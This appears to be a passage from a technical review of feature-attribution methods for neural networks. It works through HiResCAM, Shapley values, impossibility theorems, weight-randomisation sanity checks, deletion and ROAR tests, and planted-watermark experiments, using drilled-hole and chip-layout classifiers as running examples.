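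Draelos and Carin's conclusion that proof is the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of model seems too strong. Zhang's group planted a trigger in a hotspot detector, so they knew a cause of its outputs without a proof and could check whether the explanation identified that cause.

The proof also establishes only how much a cell contributed, not which of the many voxels that feed into it were responsible.

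### Whether the drilled-hole network qualifies

The Iowa State network does not meet the conditions, because Ghadai and colleagues placed a layer of 128 neurons between the last feature maps and the output. If these neurons apply a ReLU, as such layers usually do, the score is not a weighted sum of the cells. The group also averaged the gradients, so their maps have the Grad-CAM problem.

Switching to HiResCAM would not have restored the guarantee. Suppose the activations over hole B add up to its ratio of 6, and the whole score comes from one of the 128 neurons, which computes max(0, 6 − 5) = 1. The gradient is 1 at each cell over the hole, so HiResCAM attributes a total of 6 to hole B when the score is only 1. If a second neuron caps the score and the ratio is 8, the gradient is 0 and the hole disappears from the map. Gradient times input made the same errors on the two-hole block. Draelos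 and Carin wrote that they knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every architecture.

The group could have removed the 128 neurons and connected the feature maps directly to the output, but this would have limited what the network could learn. No single cell in the last layer has information about hole B's full depth, so the network would have to compute the depth-to-diameter ratio as a sum, with each cell along a hole contributing its own length divided by the hole's diameter. For a part with one hole, the total would be the ratio, and a bias of −5 would make the score positive whenever the hole was too deep.

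This fails for a part with two holes, because two sound holes with ratios of 3 add up to 6 and the network rejects the part. If each hole's opening subtracted 5 instead, the two-hole block would score (4 − 5) + (6 − 5) = 0, because the spare depth in hole A would cancel the excess in hole B. A HiResCAM map of either network would be faithful, but the networks would be worse at judging parts.

More convolutional layers would solve this by letting a cell depend on an entire hole, so that the network makes the comparison before the last feature map. The guarantee would then hold, but each cell would depend on so much of the part that its position would be weaker evidence of where the cause is.

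### What the axioms promise

For networks outside these cases, the usual argument for integrated gradients and Shapley values is that they satisfy certain axioms. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that a statement such as "integrated gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, so it holds for every dataset and architecture.

Completeness, also called efficiency or local accuracy in the literature on Shapley values, is a weak requirement by itself. On the original two-hole block, a method that attributed 1 to hole A and 0 to hole B would be complete, because the attributions add up to the correct total.

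Other axioms rule this out. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of 0 for any part that never changes the score, and symmetry requires equal attributions for parts that always have the same effect. Additivity requires that when two scores are added, each part's attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for the two scores. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all four axioms. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that they are also the only attributions that satisfy a different set of axioms. That set includes consistency, which requires that a part's attribution not fall if its effect on the score grows.

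Integrated gradients also satisfies two axioms that Sundararajan's group proposed and that *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates. Sensitivity requires that a feature get a nonzero attribution if the design and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. The plain gradient fails this on the capped block, where it gives hole B an attribution of 0. Implementation invariance requires that two networks have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if their internal calculations differ.

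Shapley values are unique only once someone has decided what the score is when a feature is missing. Suppose that half the holes in the training data are deep and wide, and the other half are shallow and narrow. A classifier uses only depth, scoring deep holes 1 and shallow holes 0. One option is to draw the missing depth from all the parts. Knowing that a hole is wide then leaves the expected score at 0.5, so for a deep, wide hole, depth gets the entire 0.5 above the average and diameter gets 0.

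The other option is to draw the missing value only from parts that match the known features. A wide part is then always deep, so knowing the diameter alone raises the expected score to 1. Depth and diameter each get 0.25, although the classifier never uses the diameter. Both sets of numbers are Shapley values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that most software uses the first option because it is much easier to estimate. It is also the right option for finding out what the classifier relied on, despite the unrealistic combinations it produces.

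In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that trying to fix such problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. They also doubt that people want an explanation to divide the score fairly. For a designer, two simple faults are enough to justify that doubt.

### Either hole or both

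Suppose a classifier rejects a block if hole A or hole B is too deep, and in one block both are too deep. Another block has two holes that are each acceptable alone but too close together. The large part that Ghadai and colleagues tested contains both kinds of fault. The table gives the score for each combination of holes, with solid metal in place of any missing hole.

| | Both holes too deep | Holes too close together |
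|---|---|---|
| Score with neither hole | 0 | 0 |
| Score with hole A only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with hole B only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both holes | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each hole | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion of each hole | 0 | 1 |
| Holes the designer must fix | both | either one |

The first block has the same Shapley values as the capped block with two bad holes. In the second, the first hole added contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so the average is again 0.5. The two maps are identical, although the blocks need different repairs. More computing time wouldn't distinguish them, because the attributions must add up to 1 and the two holes have interchangeable effects, so every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry gives each hole 0.5.

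Occlusion distinguishes the two blocks but violates completeness, since its attributions add up to 0 for the first block and 2 for the second. The first result is also easy to misread, because two zeros could mean either that each hole is enough on its own to cause the rejection or that neither hole affects it.

The missing information is how the two holes interact. Writing $v$ for the score with the listed holes present, the interaction is

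$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

which is −1 for the first block and +1 for the second. Computing it takes four runs of the classifier. A part with ten holes has 45 pairs, so removing every hole and every pair of holes takes 55 runs in addition to the original one, which is still feasible for a fast classifier. But if three or more holes are each enough for a rejection, removing pairs will never change the verdict.

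Either hole alone is sufficient for the first block to be rejected, so neither is necessary. The second block is rejected only if it has both holes, so each is necessary but not sufficient. A single number per hole can express this difference only if the user knows whether it measures necessity or sufficiency. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons. It finds that necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous. Both are generally impractical to compute, except in restricted settings such as features with only two values.

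### Different methods describe different changes

Shapley values and occlusion disagree about these blocks because they try different changes to the design. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this idea into a general result. They proved that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model $g$ to the classifier's behaviour around one input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\; \ell(S, g, x, \xi)$$

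Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches the classifier after that change. The methods differ in which changes they sample (the neighbourhood) and in whether $g$ must match the classifier's score or the slope of that score.

| Method | Changes to the design | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts in every value | Slope |
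| Gradient × input | Scaling all values down very slightly | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling all values down by any amount, as far as zero | Slope |
| Occlusion | Single parts | Score |
| LIME | Random removals, with more weight on copies close to the original | Score |
| Kernel SHAP | Random removals with Shapley weights | Score |

The other two are SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a version of LIME for continuous values. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework.

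This explains why the gradient and integrated gradients disagreed about hole B on the capped block. The gradient's 0 is right for small changes in depth, and the 1 from integrated gradients is right for removing the hole. Either value would mislead a designer who used it for the other kind of change, for example by relying on the 1 when the depth can only be reduced by a tenth of an inch.

No linear explanation can be right for both. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation fits the classifier closely in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the distance between the classifier and the best linear model. For the capped score, which ranges from 0 to 1, that distance is 5/12 over ratios from 0 to 8, so even the best straight line is off by that much somewhere. The theorem doesn't apply if the classifier is linear, because one explanation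 can then fit everywhere.

In their experiments, which attribution method did best depended largely on the test. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering those features should hardly affect the prediction. When the researchers replaced the features with zeros, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

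Han and colleagues recommend the gradient and related noise-based methods for continuous inputs, partly because these recover the coefficients of a linear model exactly. Most other methods recover each coefficient multiplied by its input. It seems more useful for a designer to start from the change he can make. If he can remove a via, he needs a method based on removal, but if he can only widen a gap by a few nanometres, the gradient is closer to what he needs.

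### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for flexible models, using SHAP or integrated gradients to infer the effect of a small change to a design can be no better than guessing. A large attribution for hole depth, for instance, does not guarantee that a slightly shallower hole would have a lower rejection score.

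The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A linear method explains a sum of functions by adding up the explanations of the individual functions. The models must come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

Three classifiers whose only input is the ratio of one hole illustrate the argument. Each outputs a score of 0 for a solid block and 1 at the actual ratio of 6.

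| Classifier | Score at 5.9 | Score at 6 | Effect of a slightly shallower hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 at 5 to 1 at 6 | 0.9 | 1 | Lower score |
| Rises to 1 by 5.5 and stays there | 1 | 1 | None |
| Rises to 1.2 at 5.8, then falls to 1 at 6 | 1.1 | 1 | Higher score |

With a solid block as the baseline, completeness forces the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for all three. A user who has only the attribution must give the same answer for each, so he will be wrong about at least two.

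SHAP usually compares the score with an average over many designs rather than with one baseline. The bump in the third classifier would then change the average slightly. But a rich class also contains a classifier with the same bump and a small dip elsewhere that restores the average. The dip changes the average only if some of the averaged designs lie outside the region where the user wants to know the model's behaviour. With more features, linearity means one can add such bumps and dips to one feature's term without analysing the rest of the model.

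To make "no better than guessing" precise, let $p$ be the rate at which a decision rule correctly answers "yes, the score will fall", in the worst case over models for which that is true. Let $q$ be the corresponding rate for "no". A coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time has $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$. The theorem states that every rule based only on the attribution satisfies

$$p + q \le 1$$

which a coin also achieves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result to describing a model's local behaviour, finding spurious features and recommending changes that would reverse a decision.

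The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP misleads users about most trained classifiers. A network trained on drilled holes would probably learn a score that rises with depth, like the first classifier in the table. But a user who assumes this is relying on his knowledge of the network or of drilling, because the attribution alone is equally compatible with the third classifier.

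The theorem doesn't apply to simpler models. A user who knows that the score is linear can divide a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average to get the coefficient, which determines the effect of every change to that feature. (This fails for hole A in the depth-adding classifier, where the distance is zero.) The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but it doesn't show how small the change has to be.

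The most practical way around this problem is to choose a specific question first and then test it directly on the classifier. Bilodeau's group point out that once the task is concrete, running the model repeatedly can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. To learn whether a hole 2.9 inches deep would score lower than one 3.0 inches deep, an engineer can change the depth and run the classifier again. Deylami's group did this when they checked their SHAP values by editing the block. Answering a question about every possible small change would take many more runs, especially if the design has many dimensions.

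### How much an explanation narrows things down

Günther and colleagues extend the pessimistic result to methods that the theorem does not cover, including the plain gradient. They consider every model the classifier could be, given what the user already knows and the score for this design. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these models to a simpler set. They measure a set's complexity by its Rademacher complexity, which is higher the better the models in the set can fit random labels.

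This definition excludes some explanations that would otherwise count as faithful. An explanation that repeats the score is accurate about the model, but it rules out no candidates. The gradient of a decision tree rules out only a few, because the tree's output is constant except at its thresholds. The gradient is therefore almost always zero, which shows only that the design isn't exactly on a threshold.

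The gradient is also not informative for differentiable functions in general. We can bend any candidate function in a tiny region around the design until it has the right gradient there, without changing its output on any other design in the sample. The gradient is also uninformative if the classifier is nearly linear but has tiny, steep ripples, because it then measures the slope of a ripple and not the overall trend. SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

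Attributions can be informative when the user knows more about the classifier. Gradients are informative if the score has small slopes and curves only gently, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. A developer can also supply this knowledge by showing that the explanation holds throughout a region around the design. For hole B, the developer could confirm that the score falls steadily as the depth decreases from 3.0 inches to 2.5.

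Günther and colleagues call current local explanations meaningless unless the developer makes such an assurance. That claim is too strong for a designer's purposes. They measure what an explanation reveals about the classifier's outputs on other designs. If filling in hole B reverses the verdict on this block, the designer has learned something useful, even if he still knows almost nothing about how the classifier treats other blocks.

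### Replies and retraining

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, agree that current SHAP scores can mislead people who make decisions with them, but argue against abandoning Shapley values. They propose a new definition of the scores that avoids the known flaws, and an efficient way to estimate them. The new definition could reduce the credit given to features that don't deserve it. If the new scores were still complete and linear, though, the limit that Bilodeau's group proved would still apply. Symmetry would also still give each hole 0.5 in both of the two-hole examples.

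Another reply is that an attribution method can fail some tests because of the network's weaknesses. Researchers often call a method unreliable if a barely visible change to an image alters its map. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found that such changes can also alter the verdict. When they added a little random noise to 1,000 copies of an image, a network classified only about 25 of them correctly. A faithful map should change when the model's behaviour changes, so they compare maps only between images with nearly the same raw score. This makes the test fairer, but two designs can have the same score for different reasons, and their faithful maps would then differ too.

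Even an attribution that is right about the model may not hold after retraining. If deep holes in the training data also tend to be wide, one classifier may rely mainly on depth and another, trained on the same data from a different random start, mainly on diameter. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. If two features have opposite orders in two models, a ranking that reflects both models must change, and one that stays the same must be wrong about one of them or declare a tie. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

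(Their paper describes the theorem of Bilodeau's group as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.)

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie between features that the data cannot separate. These are rankings of overall importance, not attributions for a single design. For a designer with a rejected part, averaging would be a problem because it describes what models trained on this data tend to rely on, while the one model that rejected his part may have relied almost entirely on the diameter.

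## Experiments on whether maps reflect what the model learned

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, so they don't show how well attribution maps work on ordinary trained networks. Researchers can test this by erasing what a network has learned and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, it didn't depend much on the training.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution maps on several image networks. The largest was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step.

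The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU, which gives crisper pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed. An engineer debugging a network with either of these last two methods would have got nearly the same picture from a network that had learned nothing.

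The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depends on how the maps are compared. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the attributions became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero when signs were included, but stayed high for absolute values. Many heatmaps show only absolute values, so a viewer would see the bird whether or not those weights were random.

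The outline remains visible because these methods multiply by the input, so a background of zeros stays blank whatever the weights are. For the same reason, if the baseline is a solid block, even a network with random weights would produce a map of the two holes.

The plain gradient can also trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even if the filter is random.

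In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit and integrated gradients still showed its shape.

### Objections to the weight test

Later repetitions gave mixed results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changes the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still showed a bird after the weights in several blocks were randomized.

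The result also depends on how many layers are randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports the test for a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images from its apple classes. With random weights in only the final classification layer, the new maps' correlation with the originals was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. With the next block randomised as well, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81. With the whole network randomised, the correlations were 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for SmoothGrad, so both methods were sensitive to randomising the full network.

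The result of a randomisation test can depend entirely on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped with the original brightest tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity, a common measure, was still 0.963 out of a possible 1, which would suggest that the maps had hardly changed, but it is high for almost any two smooth maps with no negative values.

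Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise would get an excellent score, because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well in the test.

Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map has to show the lake as dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer. In one such network, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomised, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

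Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and compared the effects with the maps. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although Guided Backprop does worse than those three in the test that randomizes the weights. This is a good reason not to rank methods by the weight test, but it is a weaker defence of Guided Backprop, because its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, and the objection about intact lower layers doesn't apply in that case.

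But a random network and a trained one can have similar maps because the image contains only one thing to highlight. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) give the example of a handwritten digit on an empty background. When they used images with several objects, Guided Backprop passed the test.

Researchers now choose their comparisons more carefully. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out the structural similarity index that Adebayo's group used, citing the criticism by Binder's group. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate, also compares each map with the raw input to see how much of the resemblance comes from the input. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well in that paper. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails them completely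 is a poor choice for explaining a rejection, but passing doesn't guarantee that the method will highlight the right hole.

### Deleting the highlighted parts

A deletion test keeps the network unchanged and removes parts of the design in order, starting with the most highlighted, plotting the score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the most highlighted parts first, so the score should rise early.

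On the original two-hole block, the scores as the software fills the holes are 1, 0 and 0 if the map ranks hole B first, and 1, 1 and 0 if it ranks hole A first. If both holes have a ratio of 8 under the capped score, the scores are 1, 1 and 0 in either order, so the test can't distinguish between the maps.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a deletion test can mislead badly when the damaged inputs look unlike the training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

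Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the damaged images and measure the accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on small photographs, where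 accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Guided Backprop were removed.

But ROAR tests a new network rather than the one that produced the maps, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It measures whether the remaining pixels still contain enough information for the new network to classify the image. If an image contains the same clue twice, removing one copy may not affect accuracy, even if the original network relied on that copy alone.

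### Suppressor variables

The difference between the two tests is clearest in an artificial dataset that Hooker's group built. Each example has 16 features, but only four carry information about the label. The other 12 are suppressor variables, like age in the blood-pressure example: they contain the same noise as the informative four, so a linear model can use them to cancel it. When the researchers deleted these 12 first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began deleting the informative features.

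Suppose a scanner measures the depth of a drilled hole, but its readings are off by an amount $e$ that changes from day to day. It also measures a reference hole of known depth, which reveals the error. If the true depth is $d$, the classifier receives

$$x_1 = d + e, \qquad x_2 = e$$

For a hole half an inch wide, the greatest allowed depth is 2.5 inches, so a good rejection score is

$$S = x_1 - x_2 - 2.5 = d - 2.5$$

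The scanner's error has nothing to do with whether a part is faulty, so $x_2$ alone is useless for judging the part. But without $x_2$, the classifier would reject a sound hole 2.4 inches deep on a day when the error is 0.2, because the reading would be 2.6.

Another hole, measured on the same day, really is too deep at 2.6 inches. The readings are 2.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 2.8 to $x_1$ and −0.2 to $x_2$. Both attributions are faithful, because changing $x_2$ to 0.4 would lower the score to −0.1 and reverse the verdict. But the reference reading, $x_2$, isn't a design fault, and changing it wouldn't repair the part.

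Hooker's group counted the fast drop without retraining as a failure of the deletion test because the deleted features were uninformative. But the linear model did depend on those features, so a deletion test without retraining is closer to what an engineer needs for finding model causes, provided that the damaged inputs aren't too strange. ROAR is better suited to finding which features carry information about faults.

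### Blurry maps and better replacements

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the highlighted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time without the scattered pixels and 28% without the rectangle. The rectangle would therefore score as a much better explanation under ROAR, even though neither removal used any information from a network.

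They then blurred the maps from various methods. They prove that blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Grad-CAM's maps are naturally smooth, and it was among the best methods in the ROAR test on small photographs. The researchers who ran that test suspected that smoothness was the reason and smoothed their own method's maps, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM's.

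A successor called ROAD ("remove and debias") fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which keeps the damaged image closer to a normal one and avoids retraining the network. Domeniconi and colleagues use a version that removes the most important pixels from one copy of the image and the least important from another, then averages the difference in the network's confidence between the two copies over several amounts of removal. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

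ROAD at least gave low scores to obviously meaningless maps, such as random noise. Average Drop, the test in which Sun's group faded the unhighlighted parts of each clip, didn't always do so. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score, because nothing fades. A map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real maps.

Sun's group found smaller drops for its own detector, which could mean that the detector's maps were more faithful or just that they highlighted more of each clip.

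### How the choice of test changed a breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of map for a transformer network that sorts breast scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. The network divides each slice of a scan into patches, which they deleted in four ways. Two methods replaced them with values darker or brighter than any in the test scans, and the third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, made the network skip the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

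| Order of deletion | Extreme black | Darkest value in the scan | Extreme white | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With extreme black, all the methods are about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, HiResCAM is clearly better than random but still much worse than Grad-CAM, though HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this transformer.

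Which method did best also depended on the test. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the network's attention weights, did best over the first 30% of deletions, while Grad-CAM did best on the full insertion test. To compare Grad-CAM fairly with maps that don't depend on a class, the researchers averaged its maps over all three classes. Its deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not much better than random, which suggests that much of Grad-CAM's lead came from access to the class.

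The study covers only one network, which classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking may not apply elsewhere. But Poolpol and colleagues are right that a map can be faithful to a poor classifier. The large effect of the black patches is a reason to be cautious about deletion tests that use an arbitrary replacement value.

Filling in a whole hole in a drilled part gives an ordinary block that could have been in the training data. A deletion test on whole holes would therefore avoid much of the problem of testing the classifier on unfamiliar shapes, though it couldn't show which part of a hole mattered.

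### A watermark in three roles

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by adding a clue to the training data, so that they know what would be useful for a network to learn. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They laid a translucent, light-coloured watermark over the upper part of some images and trained networks in three settings.

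In the informative setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped distinguish the classes. In the uninformative setting, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it. In the third setting, no training image had it. The researchers used five random splits of the data and trained five networks on each.

The networks in the informative setting learned the shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time when watermarks remained more common on dogs, but 79% of the time when watermarks were equally common on both. The networks from the uninformative setting scored about 89% in both tests.

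Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark. They took the absolute value of every attribution and divided the average over the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the watermark's pixels got, on average, twice as much attribution as the average pixel in the image. The table gives the average ratios for watermarked cats. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backprop, and Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. The last row is an edge filter, a fixed formula that doesn't use a network.

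| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area had a ratio of about 1. Across the three settings, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An engineer looking at these maps would see a bright watermark in every case and could easily conclude that each network had learned the shortcut.

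The 3% figure compares only the first two settings. Over all three, the training setting explained 8% to 31%, mostly because attributions to the watermark were highest in networks trained without watermarks. So training did affect the maps, but in nearly the opposite way from what someone looking for a shortcut would expect.

The ratios also depended on how colours were encoded. When Clark and colleagues reversed the scale so that dark pixels had high values, the networks were just as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the basic rule of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. Both methods had a baseline of zero, which meant black before the reversal and white after it, so a light watermark was now close to the baseline. The αβ-rule and Deconvolution still gave the watermark extra attribution, which suggests they respond more to its edges than to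 its brightness.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the overall brightness of photographs of animals and vehicles. For most methods, brighter test images raised the share of attribution that went to lightness, whether or not brightness had been informative in training. Deconvolution responded only in networks for which brightness was a clue, which is what an engineer would want.

The finding casts doubt on earlier successes, including a well-known map that highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That network may well have relied on the watermark, but these results suggest the map could have looked similar even if it had not.

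### How far the watermark result goes

The study tests whether attributions follow the information in the training data, which isn't quite the same as testing whether they are faithful. A watermark may mislead a network that has never encountered one. The accuracy of the networks from the third setting fell from 90% to 87% when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark probably influenced some of their outputs, and a faithful map should highlight it in those cases.

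A watermark that is uninformative in training can also be a suppressor variable. Because it covers part of the picture, a network may learn to subtract it to recover the animal underneath. Comparing each ratio with how much adding the watermark changed the network's output would have shown how much of the attribution was justified.

Even so, the comparison between the first two settings is hard to dismiss. The two groups of networks had nearly the same maps, although one group lost 13 percentage points when the shortcut stopped working and the other lost almost nothing.

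Taking absolute values may have hidden part of the difference. If a network uses the watermark as evidence for a dog, the attributions over it should tend to share a sign, whereas positive and negative attributions could cancel if the network merely corrects for the watermark. Adebayo's group had found that random weights scrambled the signs of integrated gradients while the absolute values kept the shape of the bird, so a signed version of the watermark test seems worthwhile.

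The networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and all the methods ran with their default settings. The five methods didn't include Grad-CAM, which the Iowa State group used for drilled parts. Grad-CAM may be less prone to the problem because it uses the network's later features instead of individual pixels. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for preferring Grad-CAM, but they rely on earlier research and don't test the claim with a planted clue.

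### When maps did find the planted object

Yona and Greenfeld got much more encouraging results using images with several objects. They put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify the object from one group of classes and ignore the other object. Before this training, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted both halves of the espresso and baboon image. After it, both methods highlighted only the espresso.

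They also added rectangles and circles to handwritten digits and trained two networks on these images. One had to identify the digit and the other the added shape, and both were right 99% of the time. In the examples shown, each network's map highlighted the object it had to identify. This is good evidence that the maps depended on what the networks had learned, because the images were the same and only the task differed.

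These experiments differ from the watermark study in several ways. The baboon sat beside the espresso, so the network could ignore the baboon, whereas the watermark covered part of the animal. The espresso alone determined the correct answer, but the watermark was only a partial clue that the networks could combine with the animal itself. Four of the five methods in the watermark study use the input values to divide up the score, which makes bright pixels count for more, while the plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye from a few examples, whereas Clark and colleagues measured thousands. Running both tasks with the same networks and methods would show which of these differences matters most.

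Domeniconi and colleagues planted small circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each background was equally likely to appear with any shape, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so the networks almost certainly relied on the shape. An edge filter would do badly on these images because the whole background is full of edges.

The dataset was used mainly to judge the tests themselves, by comparing each test's scores for ten attribution methods with how closely the maps matched the planted shapes. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the true match, and ROAD's was much higher. ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so it can't distinguish a sharp highlight from a broad one if the order is the same. Combining ROAD with a penalty for large highlights and a check on the map's stability gave the best result on this dataset.

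### Holes and edges in designs

Machine parts are more like the handwritten digits than the crowded picture-book pages. Most of a drilled block is uniform metal, and the hole stands out whether or not it is too deep. An edge filter would mark the hole and the block's outer edges even though it encodes nothing about drilling. In a chip layout, every wire has a sharp boundary, including the wires that print correctly.

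The pictures of highlighted holes from Iowa State are therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the drilling rules. Grad-CAM has done better than most methods in tests that randomise the weights, so its maps of drilled parts probably depend partly on training. But they could still highlight good and bad holes alike, for example if the network learned to find holes first and classify them as good or bad only in a later layer.

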